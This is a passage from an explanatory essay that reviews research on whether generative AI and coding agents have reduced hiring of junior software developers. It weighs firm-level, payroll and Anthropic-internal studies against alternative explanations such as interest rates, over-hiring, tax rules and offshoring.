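Another approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) do this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs. The data provider's algorithm classified which positions were junior.

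From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that affects a firm's whole staff, and again found a drop of about 9%.

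As in the payroll data, junior employment fell mainly because hiring slowed. A 9% fall in junior employment can result from a larger fall in hiring. If people stay junior for three years and a firm normally replaces them at a steady rate, it replaces half its juniors in six quarters. To have 9% fewer juniors at the end of that time, it must have cut hiring by about 18%. If it kept hiring at the reduced rate, it would have 18% fewer juniors three years after the cut began.

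Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how these results can be consistent with the trials in which AI appeared to help less experienced developers most. Suppose the clinic's supplier has enough routine work for ten juniors, and AI takes over 30% of it. The rest would keep seven juniors busy at their old speed. If AI also makes them 25% faster, the supplier needs only 7 / 1.25 = 5.6. A trial would show a large benefit to juniors even though the supplier needed 44% fewer of them. The number of juniors needed could recover if clients ordered more software, or if faster juniors took over some of the seniors' work.

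Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison also has weaknesses. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do are larger and may differ in other ways that affect hiring. The definition of an adopter also misses firms whose engineers use AI without any special hire, which probably makes the measured effect too small. Finally, a gap between firms can appear without any overall loss of junior jobs. If adopters turned away eight of every 100 juniors and the other firms hired all eight, the comparison would still show a gap of about 9%.

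It is also odd that junior employment at adopters started falling in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and coding agents barely existed. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though their data can't test this. They add that the decline could prove temporary if firms expected too much of AI. Agents have since improved enough that some of those expectations may have come true, but the data end in 2025, too early to show it.

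### What job advertisements ask juniors to do

Employment figures show how many juniors firms want, but not which tasks firms want juniors to do. To find out, Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model match a sample of job advertisements to a standard list of work tasks. After 2023, advertisements for juniors at firms that adopted AI became less likely to include tasks AI could do. Advertisements for seniors showed no similar change.

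They also found no measurable shift of senior work into junior jobs, which gives no support to the hope that beginners will start at a higher level. If the clinic's supplier expected juniors to spend their time on design now that agents write the code, its advertisements for juniors should mention design more often. Up to early 2025, firms seem to have removed routine tasks from junior jobs without adding harder ones.

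But job advertisements don't always match the work people do. A firm may give a new junior engineer design work that the advertisement didn't mention, or list requirements it later ignores. The sample also covers all occupations, so software could be an exception.

The payroll study offers some indirect evidence on which kinds of knowledge employers still want. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice, mentors and repeated experience. For example, knowing the command that sends a text is codified knowledge, while sensing that a reminder system will fail when the clinic opens a second branch is mostly tacit. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and grew faster among experienced workers in those that rely on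 tacit knowledge.

They also used records of what people ask Claude to do, which Anthropic sorts into handing over a task and getting help with it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards handing over tasks. This link weakened steadily with age. Employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2.4 points more for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards getting help.

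This is roughly what we would expect if judgement had gained value relative to routine execution. It also suggests that employers want the kind of knowledge that beginners have least of and must largely learn on the job. However, these studies measured age, seniority and occupation, not judgement itself. A 45-year-old may keep a job because of a good reputation or because dismissing someone is expensive.

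### Other explanations for the decline

Critics have offered several reasons why young developers might be struggling that have nothing to do with AI.

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring people who will take years to become productive. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Adjusting for rates barely changed their estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment at firms that adopted AI responds more strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy.

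**Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022** could produce the same pattern as AI, because a firm that hired two years' worth of juniors in 2021 can stop hiring for a while without dismissing anyone. But we would expect that surplus to have cleared by 2026, and the gap was still growing. Young people in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a return to normal. Hosseini and Lichtinger still found the drop after allowing for separate junior and senior trends in each industry.

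Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so problems specific to software can't explain the whole pattern. But because this result excludes developers, it can't show why young developers in particular lost ground. Over-hiring may explain much more of the fall in software than in other fields.

**Tax rules.** From 2022, US firms had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it at once, which raised the immediate cost of employing developers. In 2025, Congress reversed this for work done in the United States. The rule applied to seniors' salaries as well as juniors', so it doesn't obviously explain why employers became less willing to hire young people. Firms short of cash might still have saved money by hiring fewer beginners.

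More computer science graduates would mean more competition for each job. That could explain why so many have trouble finding work, but more applicants wouldn't by themselves reduce the number of young people in work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI also advertised fewer junior jobs, which points to weaker demand.

**Work may have moved abroad.** Jobs that people can do from home are often the easiest to send to another country. But adjusting for working from home narrowed the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern broadly remains when they consider outsourcing. US payroll records don't show, however, whether a particular firm filled its next junior post in another country.

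No single alternative explanation accounts for the whole pattern well, but several could each account for part of it. The result with all three adjustments, 8 points with an interval that includes zero, reflects that uncertainty better than the 19% does.

### Why other studies find little effect

Other researchers have looked for damage from AI in broader figures and found little. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) reports no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations. It does report a 14% relative decline in the hiring of young people into those occupations, but the decline is barely statistically significant and could partly reflect errors in survey data. In July, Fortune (2026) reported McCrory's summary of 18 months of Anthropic's economic research, which found no significant impact on the US labour market so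 far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June.

These results don't contradict the payroll study, whose own first finding is that AI has caused no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in its sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. About 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so an 11% fall there removes at most

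0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6% of all jobs. A change that is serious for new graduates would hardly show up in a national total. Unemployment figures could miss it too, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop or returns to university isn't an unemployed developer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's sample has a larger share of big firms and exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, while the surveys reach few young people in any one occupation, so their estimates are imprecise. US government records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

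### Anthropic's own workforce

Unlike national records, Anthropic's study of its own staff shows how far a particular firm relies on agents. It also shows a much sharper change. Wilmers, McCrory and colleagues found that juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to 腾讯科技. If its technical staff also tripled, every 100 people would have become 300, and the number of juniors would have gone from 21 to 42. Anthropic may therefore employ more juniors than before, even though junior applicants now compete for a much smaller share of the openings. Promotions also lower the junior share of staff without anyone losing a job, but they can't explain the fall in the junior share of new hires.

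The timing of the decline fits the spread of agents better here than in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. Job advertisements for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, and teams in core technical areas began discussing the lower demand in January. By April, engineering and research teams were systematically giving junior posts lower priority. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

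Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on implementation and technical expertise in a particular field. Their data included hiring scorecards, staff surveys, internal messages and 17 in-depth interviews. Scorecards are more convincing than a manager's later recollection because interviewers fill them in when there is a real choice to make. But they record interviewers' impressions, and an interviewer who has heard that judgement is the scarce skill may start describing the same strong candidates as having good judgement. The scorecards also can't show whether people hired for judgement did better work than people hired for technical skill.

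Hochstein points out that managers at Anthropic now care less about specialist knowledge, so juniors' lack of it isn't why the company turned away from them. Agents can do the well-defined tasks that juniors used to get, but managers don't yet trust agents to show the judgement and independence they expect from a senior. This helps reconcile the figures with the optimism of Rieseberg, who thinks that years of accumulated knowledge about programming tools matter less than they used to. A junior who can already work independently may have less specialist knowledge to catch up on, while one who would have learned to work independently on the job may be less likely to be hired.

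The study also reports that the number of engineers per product manager at Anthropic has risen to 17, which surprised Hochstein. Deciding what to build is traditionally a large part of a product manager's job, so we might have expected Anthropic to need more product managers as code became easier to produce. Engineers may be doing more of the problem framing themselves. They also spend more time in meetings, which Wilmers and colleagues think may reflect more strategic work. The ratio alone can't confirm that engineers are doing more framing, because Anthropic might just have needed engineers more urgently.

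Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) recounts a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the study's motives and framing. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and a report that its agents had transformed its own workforce also advertises its product. The study also describes the possibility of one-person startups earning billions with swarms of agents. Anthropic didn't respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

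The conflict of interest matters more for the claim that AI caused the decline in junior hiring than for the decline itself. Counts of junior hires come from employment records, and Anthropic would gain little by inventing a decline that makes it look bad to graduates. The cause is easier to exaggerate. A company that triples in a year has other reasons to prefer experienced people, who need less supervision when everyone around them is also new.

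Anthropic is also an unusual employer. Its staff help build some of the best AI models and get early access to them. It can attract experienced engineers whom other firms trained, so it can hire fewer juniors without running short of seniors. If every software firm did the same, they would soon be competing for a shrinking pool of experienced engineers. Shopify's large intake of interns shows that a software firm can use AI heavily and still bring in many beginners, although an internship commits the firm to much less than a permanent job does.
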